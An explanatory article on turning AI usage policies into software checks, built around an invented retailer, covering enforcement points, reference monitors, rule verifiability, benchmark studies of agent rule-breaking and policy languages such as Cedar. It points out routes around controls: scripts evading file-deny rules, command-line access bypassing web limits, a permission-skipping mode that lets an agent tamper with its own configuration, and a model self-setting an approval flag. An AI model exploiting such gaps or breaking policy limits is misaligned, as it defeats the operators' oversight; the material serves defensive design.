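# Enforcing AI usage policies in software, and checking that behaviour matches them

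## What an AI usage policy is and where software can enforce it

An AI usage policy is a written statement of what people may do with AI, or of what an AI system may do. It may be a page in a staff handbook or the terms that a model developer sets for all its customers. A written rule has an effect only if the people and programs it covers follow it, or if something stops them when they don't. Many organisations now want software to enforce their rules. They rewrite the rules in a formal language that a program evaluates, keep them under version control and test them like any other software, a practice that engineers call policy-as-code. They also place checks around the AI system that can block what it does. How well this works depends a good deal on whose policy it is and where the checks are placed.

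### Three kinds of usage policy

The most familiar kind of AI usage policy is probably the one an employer writes for its staff. It binds employees, who can face the usual workplace sanctions for breaking it. It typically covers which chatbots they may use and what data they may paste into them.

A business that runs AI agents needs rules for them too. An agent is an AI model that works in steps and can act through tools, for example by sending an email or changing a record. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, describes a procurement agent that may order only from approved vendors and needs human approval for purchases above €5,000. Nobody can discipline a program or hold it to a contract, so in practice such rules bind the people who build and run the agent, who have to make sure it follows them.

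AI providers, the companies that develop models and sell access to them, write rules for their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including individuals, businesses that build on its Claude models, and those businesses' end users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all use of its services. Both companies can cut off customers who break the rules, and OpenAI lets them appeal.

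Some rules in a company's agent policy may be there because the model provider requires them. A business that builds an agent on Claude is responsible to Anthropic for what the agent does through its tools, and if the agent talks to the public, the business must disclose that the agent is an AI. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and insurance without human review. If hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could injure someone, Anthropic requires any limits on speed, force or temperature to be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model.

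### A retailer with six rules

An invented retailer will serve as the running example. It sells household goods online, and a customer-service agent answers its customers. The agent can look up orders, change account details and issue refunds. The retailer's staff also use AI tools in their own work. Its policy has six rules:

1. Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval.
2. The agent verifies a customer's identity before any account change.
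3. No customer receives more than $300 in refunds a month.
4. The agent offers compensation only if the customer explicitly asks.
5. Unreleased financial results do not leave the company.
6. Staff put customer data only into approved AI tools.

Rules 1 to 4 apply to the agent, and rule 6 applies to staff. Rule 5 applies to both, since an analyst could paste the results into a chatbot and an agent with access to the finance folder could put them in an email. A program applying the six rules would need very different information for each. It would need the amount of one payment for rule 1, a month of payments for rule 3, and some understanding of what the customer meant for rule 4.

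### The agent loop and the places for a check

An agent runs in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the business's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with text, tool calls (requests to run a function) or both. To refund a customer for a broken blender, for example, a tool call might name the refund function, the order number and an amount of $140. The harness runs the function and, as Anthropic's developer documentation describes, sends the result back to the model, which responds again. The loop ends when the model responds with only text.

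The model only produces text that describes a refund, and other software moves the money. Koch places runtime checks at the boundary between the two, where the harness dispatches tool calls, because a program there can inspect an action before it has any outside effect. This boundary is one of six places where a business can try to apply a rule.

| Place | What a check there has to work with | Example at the retailer |
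|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing: it holds instructions to the model | "Get a manager's approval for refunds above $100" |
| Input | Messages, documents and tool results on their way to the model | A filter stops a customer message that contains disguised instructions |
| Output | Text on its way to the reader | A filter holds back a reply that offers a voucher nobody asked for |
| Tool call | The function's name and arguments, before it runs | A program stops a $140 refund that lacks an approval |
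| Network | Outgoing connections and their destinations | A firewall refuses an upload to an unapproved AI service |
| The tool itself | Every request to that tool, from any sender | The payment system rejects refunds above $100 without an approval code |

No single enforcement point suits all six rules. The agent can break rule 4 by making an offer in text, so a check on tool calls would miss it. Such a check suits rule 1 because it reads structured fields, but it covers only the calls that pass through it.

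Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, describes the limits of a rule that denies the agent access to a file. The rule covers the agent's own file tools and the common file commands that the harness recognises. The agent can still run a script that opens the file, unless the administrator also turns on a sandbox, a restriction that the operating system applies to every process the agent's commands start. Similarly, limiting the agent's web-fetching tool to certain sites achieves little if the agent can reach any address from a command line.

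A check inside a tool applies to everyone who uses that tool. The retailer's payment system would apply the $100 limit to the customer-service agent, to a human clerk and to any agent another team builds later. But it has no access to the conversation, so it cannot help enforce rule 4. The retailer can also limit the agent's tools and credentials. An agent with no access to the finance folder, for example, cannot leak from it. Koch argues that runtime checks work best when the designers have already set such limits.

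### Instructions and controls

The easiest way to apply a policy is to paste it into the system prompt, and the model will follow it most of the time. But Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen. The model can fail to follow it in a long session or an ambiguous situation, or because of a prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted in a file or web page to redirect the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a language model processes trusted and untrusted material as a single stream of tokens, the small units of text it works on. This is part of the reason instructions can fail, because the retailer's instruction and a customer's planted text can both influence the response.

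An instruction in the prompt is therefore a request to the model, while a check outside the model is a control because it works whether or not the model complies. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where the harness enforces permission rules and prompt text shapes only what the model tries to do. At the retailer, the instruction reduces how often the model requests a $140 refund without approval, and the check blocks the request if the model makes it anyway. The instruction is still useful because without it the agent would keep hitting the block while customers waited.

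A check that runs outside the model can still give unpredictable verdicts. In Claude Code, an administrator can install hooks, which are handlers that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic lists five types. The harness always runs them, whatever the agent does, but two of the types leave the verdict to a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

### Decision points, enforcement points and gateways

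"Guardrail" is a loose term for any check around a model that can block or change an input, an output or an action. Security engineers divide such a check into two jobs, deciding and enforcing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines a policy decision point as the component that evaluates the applicable policies to reach access decisions, and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions when a request comes in.

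In the blender example, the enforcement point intercepts the $140 refund before the function runs and passes the details to the decision point. The decision point finds no approval on record and returns a denial. The enforcement point blocks the function and sends the model an error with the reason, so the agent can tell the customer that a manager has to look at the case.

A policy engine is a program outside the AI model that takes a proposed action and the rules and returns allow or deny. NIST, writing about network access, defines the decision point as including both the engine and a component that passes on the engine's commands. In products for agents, the engine is usually the whole decision point. A person or a judge model (a language model that judges a case against a rule) can also be the decision point. Under Rule 1, an engine first establishes that the refund needs approval, and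 a manager then decides whether to approve it.

The division lets one engine serve many enforcement points, so the retailer can change the $100 limit once for all of them. Developers often put the enforcement point in a gateway, a shared server that carries traffic between agents, models and tools. With *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, developers attach a policy engine to a gateway. The service then checks each request against rules in a policy language such as Cedar before it allows access to a tool, and it logs the decision. The rules can refer to the user's identity and the arguments of the call, so they can limit refund amounts. Google Cloud's Agent Gateway applies allow and deny policies to traffic between agents and the services they use, including other agents.

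AWS promises reliable enforcement however developers build the agent. This holds only for traffic that goes through the gateway, so an agent that has the payment system's password and connects to it directly bypasses the check.

### The reference monitor

People worried about ways around the check long before AI agents existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and its planners had to assume that some user would write programs to attack the machine from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the reference monitor.

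- It must always run. If the designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

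*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and other groups, applies the idea to agents. It recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program, with no assumptions about how it will behave. One advantage is that the monitor blocks a forbidden action whether an attacker manipulated the model, the model made a mistake, or it has misaligned objectives. The monitor can consist of several enforcement points, such as a tool gateway and a proxy for outgoing traffic, provided that together they cover every relevant action and cannot be bypassed.

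Few real deployments fully meet all three requirements, but the requirements are useful for finding weak spots. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, even for writes to the directory that holds its own configuration. With that mode on, the check no longer always runs, and the agent may be able to tamper with it. Administrators can disable the mode through managed settings, which individual users cannot override. A policy engine with a few dozen explicit rules may well be small enough to test, but a judge model is not, because nobody can test a large language model on every text it might receive.

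Anderson's design assumes that the system has positively identified every user. If the retailer's agent has accepted an impostor as the account holder, even a perfect monitor that lets account holders change their own addresses will let the impostor change the address.

### Where policy and behaviour part

Even when the retailer has a clear policy and working software, refunds can break the rules. This can happen in four places.

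A rule may be encoded wrongly or left out of the code. Suppose a developer encodes rule 1 as a limit on single payments, and the agent pays $140 as two refunds of $70. The engine has enforced the limit exactly as written. Koch uses the term "policy fidelity" for whether a control keeps the meaning of the original rule or narrows it to something misleading. The error can be very small. Anthropic warns that a pattern meant to restrict a download command to GitHub addresses fails to match if someone types an extra space, or writes "https" where the pattern has "http". Rule 4 might be left out of the code if nobody can work out how to express it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes verifying that a formal policy captures what its writers intended as an open research problem.

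The activity may bypass the control. An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot on a private phone breaks rule 6 without going through the retailer's gateway. This is shadow AI, the use at work of AI tools that the employer has not approved or cannot see. A bypass is hard to find afterwards because it leaves no entry in the control's log.

The control may decide wrongly even when the rule is right and the case reaches it. A judge model that mistakes "this is really disappointing" for an explicit request will let through a voucher that rule 4 forbids, which is a missed violation. If it fails to recognise a real request, it will stop an offer that the rule permits, which is a false block. Human reviewers make mistakes too. For example, a manager with fifty refunds in the queue may approve them all without reading them.

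The last possible failure is that nobody checks the result. This doesn't cause violations itself, but it lets the other failures continue for months. New controls often start in a trial mode that records their verdicts without blocking anything. A team that never reads the record may not notice that the refund limit is still in trial mode a year later. The gateway's log would show this, but it would not show refunds that bypassed the gateway. To find those, somebody has to compare the log with the payment system's records and look for refunds with no matching decision.

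## Which requirements can be written as code and which cannot

A program can apply a rule only if the rule is verifiable, meaning that one can tell from a record of the agent's actions whether the agent followed it. An airline's rule that its agent may not cancel a flight that has already departed is verifiable, because the booking system holds the departure time and the log shows when the agent cancelled. A rule that the agent must not do anything unsafe is not, because two careful people could read the same complete log and disagree about whether the agent broke it.

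In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) applied this test to the policies researchers use when evaluating agents. The paper treats verifiability as a matter of degree, which suits the retailer's six rules.

| Rule | What the record must contain | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval for refunds above $100 | The amount and the approval | Whether two refunds on one order count as one |
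| 2. Identity check before account changes | The result of the check and the time of each change | What counts as a check, and which functions change an account |
| 3. At most $300 in refunds a month | Every refund to that customer | Calendar month or any 30 days |
| 4. Compensation only on explicit request | The conversation | What counts as asking "explicitly" |
| 5. Unreleased results stay inside | Outgoing messages and files | Whether a hint about the results counts |
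| 6. Customer data only in approved tools | What staff paste, and where | Whether an order number alone is customer data |

Rules 1, 2 and 3 pass once someone has made the decisions in the last column. If the finance director says that a month means a calendar month, nobody has to decide that again for later refunds. Rule 6 is worded about as clearly, but the retailer has no record to check when staff use shadow AI. Rule 5 passes in part. A program can recognise a labelled spreadsheet attached to an email, but it takes judgement to decide whether "you'll like our numbers this quarter" gives the results away.

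Rule 4 fails even though the retailer has a record of every word of every chat. "Can I have a voucher?" is an explicit request and "this is really disappointing" is not. "What are you going to do about this?" could be either, and nothing else in the log would settle it. A definition of "explicitly" would help with that one sentence, but customers will keep wording requests in ways the definition doesn't cover.

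### What safety benchmarks ask of agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. Hong and colleagues searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that introduced a safety or security benchmark for agents with tools, and narrowed 553 candidates to 80. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety policy. Another 19 stated only goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what "unsafe" meant. Seven had verifiable rules, and the remaining five gave too little information to classify.

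In the 49 benchmarks without a policy, the designers expect the agent to know what they would consider acceptable. In one of them, AgentHarm, an agent loses points for helping a user forge a passport, though nobody has told it that refusing matters more than obeying. Most people would agree with that, but other cases are much less obvious. Hong and colleagues tried to infer the unwritten rules behind some of these benchmarks from their scoring, and in one case found two almost identical questions about whether a sales lead was qualified. The designers wanted the agent to refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other, but no written rule could produce both results.

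Five of the seven verifiable policies apply to everything the agent does, and the other two cover single tasks. All five are for agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service, and none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such a policy. This makes sense because a designer can list in advance what could go wrong with a dozen booking functions, but not with a web browser and a command line. The retailer's customer-service agent is the kind that is easier to write verifiable policies for. The policies companies write may be more or less precise than these, since benchmarks reflect what researchers choose to test.

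### How much of a policy code can enforce

Even a mostly verifiable policy can contain sentences that no program can apply. In their second study, Hong and colleagues checked whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement in three policies. Two of the policies came with the benchmarks τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants. The third benchmark, MedAgentBench, tests assistants that work with medical records. It had no safety policy, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements and produced 38 more with an automated hazard analysis.

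Of 226 candidate requirements, 100 were set aside. Some of these only gave information, some asked for things outside the agent's control, and a few of the machine-written ones were impossible with the available tools.

| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench (in-car assistant) | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 | 60% |
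| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The medical policy lowers the overall share. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%. Neither figure reliably predicts the share for a new policy, because the sample is small and the researchers themselves decided what code could do.

They looked for six types of check, which would look something like this at the retailer:

| Type of check | What it does | Example at the retailer |
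|---|---|---|
| API validation | Compares a tool call with stored data before the call runs | The order belongs to the customer who wants the refund |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong format | A refund request must include an order number |
| User confirmation | Has the software, and not the model, ask the user | The customer clicks to confirm a new address |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | The chat shows a standard refund summary |
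| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of actions | No account change before a successful identity check |
| Information flow | Tracks where data may travel | Text from the finance folder cannot enter an outgoing email |

The first four take little work to build, and they covered 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements, or 95%. API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-bench. The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which take more work to build.

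Four kinds of requirement could not be written as any of the six checks. The first concerns manner, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. The second forbids the agent to make things up, and a program has no general way to tell an invented fact from a true one. The third prescribes the steps of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Code can require an identity check before a cancellation because both are tool calls, but questions in a chat are not. The fourth depends on common sense, and the researchers' example is almost word for word the retailer's rule 4: "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it".

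Another count, of the airline policy in τ²-bench, looks much less encouraging. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier database lookup, so a check that reads only the tool call cannot apply them. Much of the disagreement between the two counts seems to come from what each team allows a check to do. By Kang and colleagues' own labels, ten of the 29 need only a lookup, which a program can make itself, as the checks in Hong and colleagues' study do. Having the user confirm with a click covers some of the others, because the click leaves a record that a program can check.

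Either way, a check that sees only the tool call cannot reliably enforce Rule 4, because a call that issues a $20 voucher looks the same whether or not the customer asked for one. Kang and colleagues prove that such a check must make errors that access to the conversation would avoid. If half of these calls follow a request, the check can do no better than rate each call as 50% likely to comply, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. A check that could read the conversation perfectly would have an error of zero. In general, the extra error equals the average variance, among identical calls, in how likely each one is to comply given what came before it.

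### What happened when code enforced the rules

Many developers would still prefer to put the rules in the prompt and trust the model, partly because they expect hard checks to hinder the agent. Hong and colleagues tested this on the same three benchmarks. Every agent had the full policy in its system prompt, and some also had code checks that blocked forbidden calls and returned an error explaining why. For the agents without checks, they ran the same code without blocking any calls, to count violations.

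| Tasks and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Task success, prompt only | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, generic tools | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile users, specific tools | 62% | not measured | not measured |
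| Medical records, hostile users, generic tools | 78% | not measured | not measured |

When the rules were only in the prompt, between 20% and 78% of runs broke a rule that code could have enforced. With the checks on, no runs did, but this was guaranteed because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. Task success is a more informative measure. It rose in every comparison, although only the gains for the in-car assistant and for the medical agent with specific tools were statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that blocking an action shows the agent what it did wrong, so it tries something else instead of finishing the task incorrectly.

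Some of the violations in the table may be less clear-cut than they appear. Some checks needed information that was missing from the original tool call, so the researchers replayed that point in the run and asked the model to supply it. If the model couldn't, they counted the run as unsafe. They built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, since most of the others needed a medical expert.

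Both models are now old, and better models break fewer rules, as the drop from 52% to 20% shows. Kang and colleagues ran the airline tasks on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 24 of the tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request. Without any checks, Sonnet 4.6 got 23 of these right in all four attempts, and the other two models each got 18. These models also have successors, whose failure rates may differ.

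The same experiments suggest that code checks can make agents less reliable. Kang and colleagues added checks generated by an existing system, ToolGuard, which could not see the conversation. The share of all 50 tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 52% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checks blocked too many legitimate changes. Hong and colleagues wrote their checks by hand and left out whatever they judged unenforceable, which may be why their agents did better.

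*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) scored its checks against a separate reference version of the policy. With an open model of 26 billion parameters, the share of state-changing calls (those that alter a booking or an account) that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Because a rule that the checks had missed could show up in the score, these results are stronger evidence that code checks work than a guaranteed zero would be.

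*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) went further and proved mathematically that its policy engine decides as its formal rules require. In tests with five small and medium-sized Qwen models, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the engine and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% without the engine to 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it did not. Explanations may help, but the difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance.

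The proof covers only the requirements that the researchers formalised. A judge model that read the original policy still flagged 6.5% of runs with the engine and explanations on, compared with 9.7% without the engine. Some of those flags were mistakes, but others involved requirements that the formal rules left out. The engine also checks only tool calls. In customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the engine and 41.0% without it.

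### Why the wording stays ambiguous

Careful drafting can make more of the remaining requirements testable, but even experts leave gaps. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, went through the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench clause by clause and found 17 points where the text supports more than one reasonable action. These ambiguities exist even though Hong and colleagues count τ²-bench among the few benchmarks with verifiable rules.

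One clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". This may mean that the customer must change or cancel the reservation to get a certificate, or it may just describe the usual order of events. The benchmark uses the second reading for two tasks. GPT-5 explained the first reading to customers and withheld the certificate, and it failed both tasks in every attempt. In one attempt, it changed the customer's flights to meet the supposed condition and then issued a certificate for the correct amount, but it still failed because the scoring assumed no change to the booking.

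The benchmark's maintainers later revised both tasks to match the stricter reading but did not change the policy text. Their revision is also inconsistent about whether a customer may upgrade a cheap ticket to make it changeable, allowing this in one task and forbidding it in another. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled each point for all future tasks.

The retail policy had only two ambiguities, and neither affected any result. One is whether a failed attempt counts under the rule that the agent may call the tool for changing an order only once. The retail software blocks further changes anyway, so the agent never has to decide. The airline's software is more permissive. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy contains two warnings that the booking system does not check the policy's cancellation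 rules.

A program has to do something in every case, so whoever writes it has to pick one reading of an ambiguous rule, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. The code then applies that reading, even though the rule's text is still ambiguous. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, reading the clause on customer confirmation more permissively lowers the violation rate from 66.3% to 36.8% for the same agent behaviour.

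In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart says general words have an "open texture", meaning that people agree on whether a word applies in familiar cases but not in unfamiliar ones. Further rules of interpretation don't remove the uncertainty, because they consist of general words too.

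Hart gives two reasons why nobody can write a rule that settles every case in advance. Lawmakers don't know all the combinations of facts that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't thought about. The lawmakers who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, but they never chose between quiet and a child with a toy car, so even knowing exactly what they thought would not settle that case. Similarly, the retailer's managers were probably thinking of pushy agents and needless giveaways when they wrote rule 4. They may never have considered a customer who asks what the company normally does when a parcel is late.

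Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, thought that even the plain cases were less plain than they looked. In his example, a group of citizens wants to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but excluding it would do little to keep the park quiet and safe, which is the purpose of the ban. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller concluded that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

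That is probably too strong for everyday rules, but Fuller's kind of case arises even with rules that pass the verifiability test. If a fault in the payment system charges a customer twice for a $140 blender, rule 1 sends the correction to a manager, because it is a refund above $100. The rule presumably exists to prevent overgenerous refunds, and returning money taken by mistake isn't one. A clerk might see this and ask for an exception, but a program will apply the limit unless someone has already written in an exception for this case.

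### Vague on purpose

If some cases will always be open, a policy writer can decide them now or leave them for later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) uses "rule" for a command whose content is set before people act, and "standard" for one whose content is set afterwards, when someone judges what they did. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply because each case needs fresh thought. A precise rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times, as refunds do at the retailer, but may not be for something that happens twice a year.

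Whether a command is a rule in this sense doesn't depend on how detailed it is, a distinction that Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) restates. A rule can be one crude line or fifty fine distinctions. Crude rules tend to be over-inclusive, catching cases their purpose doesn't cover, or under-inclusive, missing cases it does cover. Adding detail can reduce both problems, but it makes the rule longer and harder to test.

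There are good arguments for leaving some requirements vague. Hart warns that a rigid definition settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Precise limits can also encourage people to work around them, as with the $140 refund paid in two halves. A vague standard can also be a sensible first step. Legislatures often demand a "safe system" of work and leave an agency to work out what that means in each industry.

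The case for precise rules is stronger when an AI model applies them. A vague rule leaves the decision to the model in each conversation. Cao found that three models resolved the same gaps differently, and that each model was also less consistent from one attempt to the next on the affected airline tasks. Two customers with the same complaint could therefore get different answers. The retailer also cannot audit those answers, because it has no standard for judging them wrong.

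Courts can make a vague standard more definite over time, because a judge's decision in a borderline case can guide later ones. An agent's decision about one customer's wording is lost when the conversation ends unless someone records it. A vague rule therefore seems reasonable if a named person reviews the doubtful cases and adds the answers to the policy. Otherwise, the rule will probably stay just as vague.

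Hart also describes two kinds of case where fixed rules work well. In the first, one easily recognised fact outweighs nearly everything else, as with the ban on killing. A leak of unreleased results is somewhat similar. In the second, people mainly need a clear line and its exact position matters less, as with which side of the road to drive on. The retailer's rule 1 is an example, because it needs some number but that number doesn't have to be $100. Rule 4 fits neither description, since the right response depends on what the customer said and how they said it.

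### Rewording rule 4

The retailer could still replace rule 4 with something a program can test. Hong and colleagues suggest a narrower version that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's response exactly matches "compensation". A more generous version could unlock vouchers as soon as a message contains any phrase from a list of four: "compensation", "compensate", "voucher" and "money back".

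Twelve invented messages show how these versions behave. For each one, a manager has decided whether the customer explicitly asked for compensation. In all twelve conversations the agent tries to issue a $20 voucher, and the check uses only the message shown.

| Customer's message | Asked? | Must contain "compensation" | Must contain a listed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like compensation for the late delivery." | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
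| "Please compensate me for the broken blender." | Yes | False block | Allowed |
| "Can I have a voucher for the trouble?" | Yes | False block | Allowed |
| "It came scratched, so I want some money back." | Yes | False block | Allowed |
| "Take something off my next order to make up for this." | Yes | False block | False block |
| "Quiero una compensación." | Yes | False block | False block |
| "I don't want compensation, just the missing lid." | No | Missed violation | Missed violation |
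| "Does my voucher from May still work?" | No | Blocked | Missed violation |
| "I returned the kettle. When do I get my money back?" | No | Blocked | Missed violation |
| "This is really disappointing." | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| "The parcel came two days late." | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Where is my order?" | No | Blocked | Blocked |

A check that only requires the message to contain the word "compensation" wrongly blocks five of the six customers who asked and lets one violation through. The longer list wrongly blocks two and lets three through. Hong and colleagues' wording is stricter than either, because it requires the whole message to be that single word. Taken literally, it would block all six customers who asked and let no violations through. With no check, no customer who asked would be blocked, but all six violations would happen.

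Adding more phrases to the list would not solve the problem. "Off my next order" would allow the fifth customer a voucher, but it would also allow one for someone who asks whether the delivery charge comes off their next order. Kang and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier system, which tested conditions about the conversation with hand-picked keyword lists that fail when people phrase things differently. Customers can also learn a fixed list. Once somebody posts online that the word "compensation" produces a voucher, passing the check will mostly show that a customer has read the post.

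Hong and colleagues call the choice between such versions an engineering decision. It is at least as much a business decision, because someone has to decide which error is worse, and a programmer choosing keywords shouldn't have to do that alone. A missed violation costs the retailer $20. With a false block, a customer with a damaged blender asks plainly for help and gets none. That may well cost the retailer more, so the longer list looks better here. For unreleased financial results, a missed violation would be the worse error.

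The retailer has two other options. It can keep the original wording and have a judge model read the conversation. Rule 4 then remains a standard, and the judge's accuracy becomes the main concern. Alternatively, the retailer can change the process to make the rule easy to test. A "Request compensation" button, always visible in the chat window, would turn an explicit request into a click that the software records and the voucher tool checks for. Some customers who ask in words will overlook the button, so the agent needs permission to point it out to them. It also needs an instruction not to mention the button to anyone else, and no check on the voucher tool can enforce that.

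## Translating policy documents into rules

The retailer's policy fits on half a page, and a programmer who can ask the managers questions could code the enforceable parts by hand. A hospital or bank may have hundreds of pages of policy that lawyers wrote for human readers, so several research teams and AWS now use language models to translate it. Either way, the programmer or model has to follow roughly the same steps, which are to find the sentences that require or forbid something, split them into single rules, fill in the details of each rule, connect its words to real tools and data, write the code, and check it. A mistake at any step can produce code that runs but enforces the wrong rule.

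### Rule 1, step by step

A filter that looks only for "must" and "shall" would miss all six of the retailer's rules, which are plain statements such as "Refunds above $100 need a manager's approval". *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called Policy to Tests, whose filter also looks for numbers, deadlines, named actors and exceptions. The filter can still miss an obligation that has none of these cues or runs over several bullet points. The pipeline works on whole paragraphs because a sentence often depends on a qualification in the next one.

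The next step is to split compound sentences into separate requirements. Rule 1 contains two: a refund above $100 needs an approval, and the approval has to come from a manager. If the managers also decide that two refunds on one order count as one refund, a third requirement applies to the order's total, and checking it requires a record of earlier payments. The example below covers single refunds only.

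Each requirement then goes into a form with fixed fields. Koch proposes seven: actor, action, resource, condition, decision, evidence and owner. Datla and colleagues' format also has fields for exceptions and for the passage that the rule came from. Rule 1 might look like this:

| Field | Entry for rule 1 |
|---|---|
| Actor | The customer-service agent |
| Action | Issue a refund |
| Resource | The retailer's money, through the payment system |
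| Condition | The amount is above $100 |
| Exception | A manager has approved this refund |
| Decision | Stop the refund and send the case to a manager |
| Evidence | The approval record and the log of the decision |
| Owner | The head of customer service |
| Source | Usage policy, rule 1 |

Once the form is filled in, Koch asks whether software should enforce the rule while the agent runs. Rule 1 is a good candidate because the limit is a number, a program can read the amount before any money is sent, and a refund is hard to recover once paid. Koch's contrasting example is a requirement that a procurement agent's ranking of suppliers stay fair and open to challenge. No check before an action can establish that the ranking meets this requirement, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review. The method is an untested proposal, and two teams might well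 fill in the form differently for the same policy.

The developer then maps the policy's words to the retailer's software. "Refund" becomes the name of the function that pays refunds, and "amount" becomes the field that holds the sum. If that field is in cents, the developer must write the $100 threshold as 10,000, because writing 100 would send every refund above $1 to a manager.

The approval needs the most care. If the refund function accepts an argument called "approved", the model could set it to "true" without asking anyone, because the model fills in the arguments of its own tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction between facts in a user's login token, which the model cannot alter, and tool inputs, which the model writes. The retailer's code should therefore check for the result of a separate approval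 tool that only managers can answer.

The code below adapts an example from AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, where a bank wants a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. It uses Dogwood, an AWS language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events.

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 10000 }
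unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"request_approval"::response{
    input.order_id:  context.input.order_id,
    input.amount:    context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

This forbids a refund above 10,000 cents ($100) unless the approval tool approved the same amount for the same order within the past hour. Without the line that compares amounts, a manager's approval of a $110 refund would also cover a $900 refund on that order. Rule 1 sets no time limit on an approval, so somebody had to choose the one-hour limit.

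### How accurately models extract rules

Datla and colleagues ran their pipeline on Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, parts of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard, and the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They used a language model to extract the rules and to judge whether each one had an objective test and what evidence a tester would need.

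| Document | Rules, without duplicates | Judged testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |

These rows add up to 385 rules, of which 239 (62%) are testable. Datla and colleagues report different totals because they also count 42 rules from a fifth source that has no row of its own.

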